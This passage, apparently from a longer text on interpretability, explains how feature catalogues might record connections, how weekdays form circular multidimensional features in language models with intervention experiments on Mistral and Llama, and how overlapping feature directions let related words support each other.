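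A larger dictionary won't necessarily help. If a network stores three colours and three shapes, six entries are enough to describe them. A larger dictionary could instead list all nine coloured shapes, which would hide the simpler structure.

The best reply is that a catalogue can record connections as well as features, listing what feeds into each feature and what the feature changes later on. The counter then has a sensible entry, and the inputs to the Arabic feature show whether it depends on letters or grammar. The chess example is also less of a problem for a transformer than it looks, because one pass through the network has a fixed number of steps, and any intermediate result that a later layer uses has to be in the activations. The rules for using those results are in the weights, which the connections describe.

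This reply keeps the catalogue but gives up the claim that each entry makes sense alone. It is not yet clear whether it works in practice. In the Anthropic test from May 2026, adding connections improved predictions about latents, but the predictions were still unreliable. A partial catalogue could still be useful because one good feature is enough to show that a model represents deception, although showing that it doesn't would take a complete list.

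### Days of the week as a circle

A catalogue can also include features that are not single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish features that need several dimensions from those that can be split into simpler features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, a map position could split into latitude and longitude, which might be roughly independent. A feature representing dog breeds could also split, because the breeds exclude one another.

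The days of the week can't split in this way if they lie in order around a circle. Number them from Monday, α = 0, to Sunday, α = 6, and place each at

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate and differ only in the second. The two coordinates also aren't independent, since a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

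A circle also suits arithmetic with days, because adding a day is a turn of about 51 degrees. Saturday is at 257 degrees, so adding two days, or 103 degrees, completes the circle and lands on Monday.

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping sparse autoencoder latents that had similar directions. An autoencoder that keeps few latents active at once tends to use many latents to represent a circle, so the circle is visible in the group but not in any single latent. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

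To find out whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can contain the circle without being able to do the task.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the activations at the word for the day. They reduced these activations to the five directions in which they varied most, and trained a linear probe to map the result onto the circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the point to Thursday's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. This left the position in the plane as the only information at that word about which day it was.

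In early layers, this moved the scores towards the answer for the new day almost as far as replacing the layer's whole activation vector did. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, its answers depended on the angle.

The autoencoder's plane gave similar results. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's token score an average of 2.01 points above the old one's, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 points, while the probe's plane left the two answers about level.

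These experiments are strong evidence that the models use the circle as a unit, though they don't show how the models add the days. Mistral also places "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so the circle can represent times between the seven points. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

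"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" proposes that an activation vector is a sum of low-dimensional features, each in its own small subspace and nearly at right angles to the rest. Features are still packed together, but a catalogue of them should list subspaces, some with more than one dimension. Someone who read a sparse autoencoder's latents one by one would find several for weekdays and could miss the order that makes them useful.

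A circle can form for different reasons. In the word-list network of Prieto and colleagues, the circle of months came from months occurring together in text. They also trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities was equally common. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it hadn't been fitted to, explaining 98% of the variance. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the activation directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. This network formed a map because the task requires positions. The weekday circle could come from words occurring together, from the needs of the task, or from both.

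### Overlap between related features

Interference has mostly appeared here as a drawback of packing features together. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that overlapping directions also encode how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" and "birthday" together suggest joy, while "surprise" and "diagnosis" suggest anxiety. Training a sparse autoencoder together with an added component for combinations cut its reconstruction error by 41% in a language model with 3 billion parameters. But this is weak evidence that overlap encodes combinations, because in an earlier version of the design, terms that simply add features up accounted for 95.5% of the correction, and a larger autoencoder might have learned some of those terms anyway.

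There is better evidence that overlap lets related features support each other, as "December" supported "Christmas" in the word-list network. How much overlap helps depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose a layer is short of room and stores word A along a direction that supplies only a share s of the correct reading. When word B is present, its overlap with A adds m to the reading. If a share c of the texts that contain B also contain A, the average squared error for A in those texts, without a ReLU, is

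c(1 − s − m)² + (1 − c)m²

The error is lowest at m = c(1 − s). With s = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the best overlap is 0.4 and the error is 0.04, compared with 0.2 for directions at right angles. The best overlap is zero if the two words never occur together, or if A's own direction already supplies the full reading, because interference then only adds error. Otherwise, some overlap acts as a sensible guess from context.

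Prieto and colleagues give a more extreme example from the same network. The network hardly registered "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half the variance, because related words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to the reading. Context improved the reading in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

The network still had to filter out a good deal of interference. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. The researchers don't yet have a full theory of when overlap helps or harms. Language models also do much more than copy lists of words.

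If language models use overlap in the same way, a researcher could easily misjudge what they contain. Someone who tested the word-list network on "Beatles" alone would conclude that it had dropped the word. Removing every overlap to get cleaner features would also remove the context that makes the word readable.
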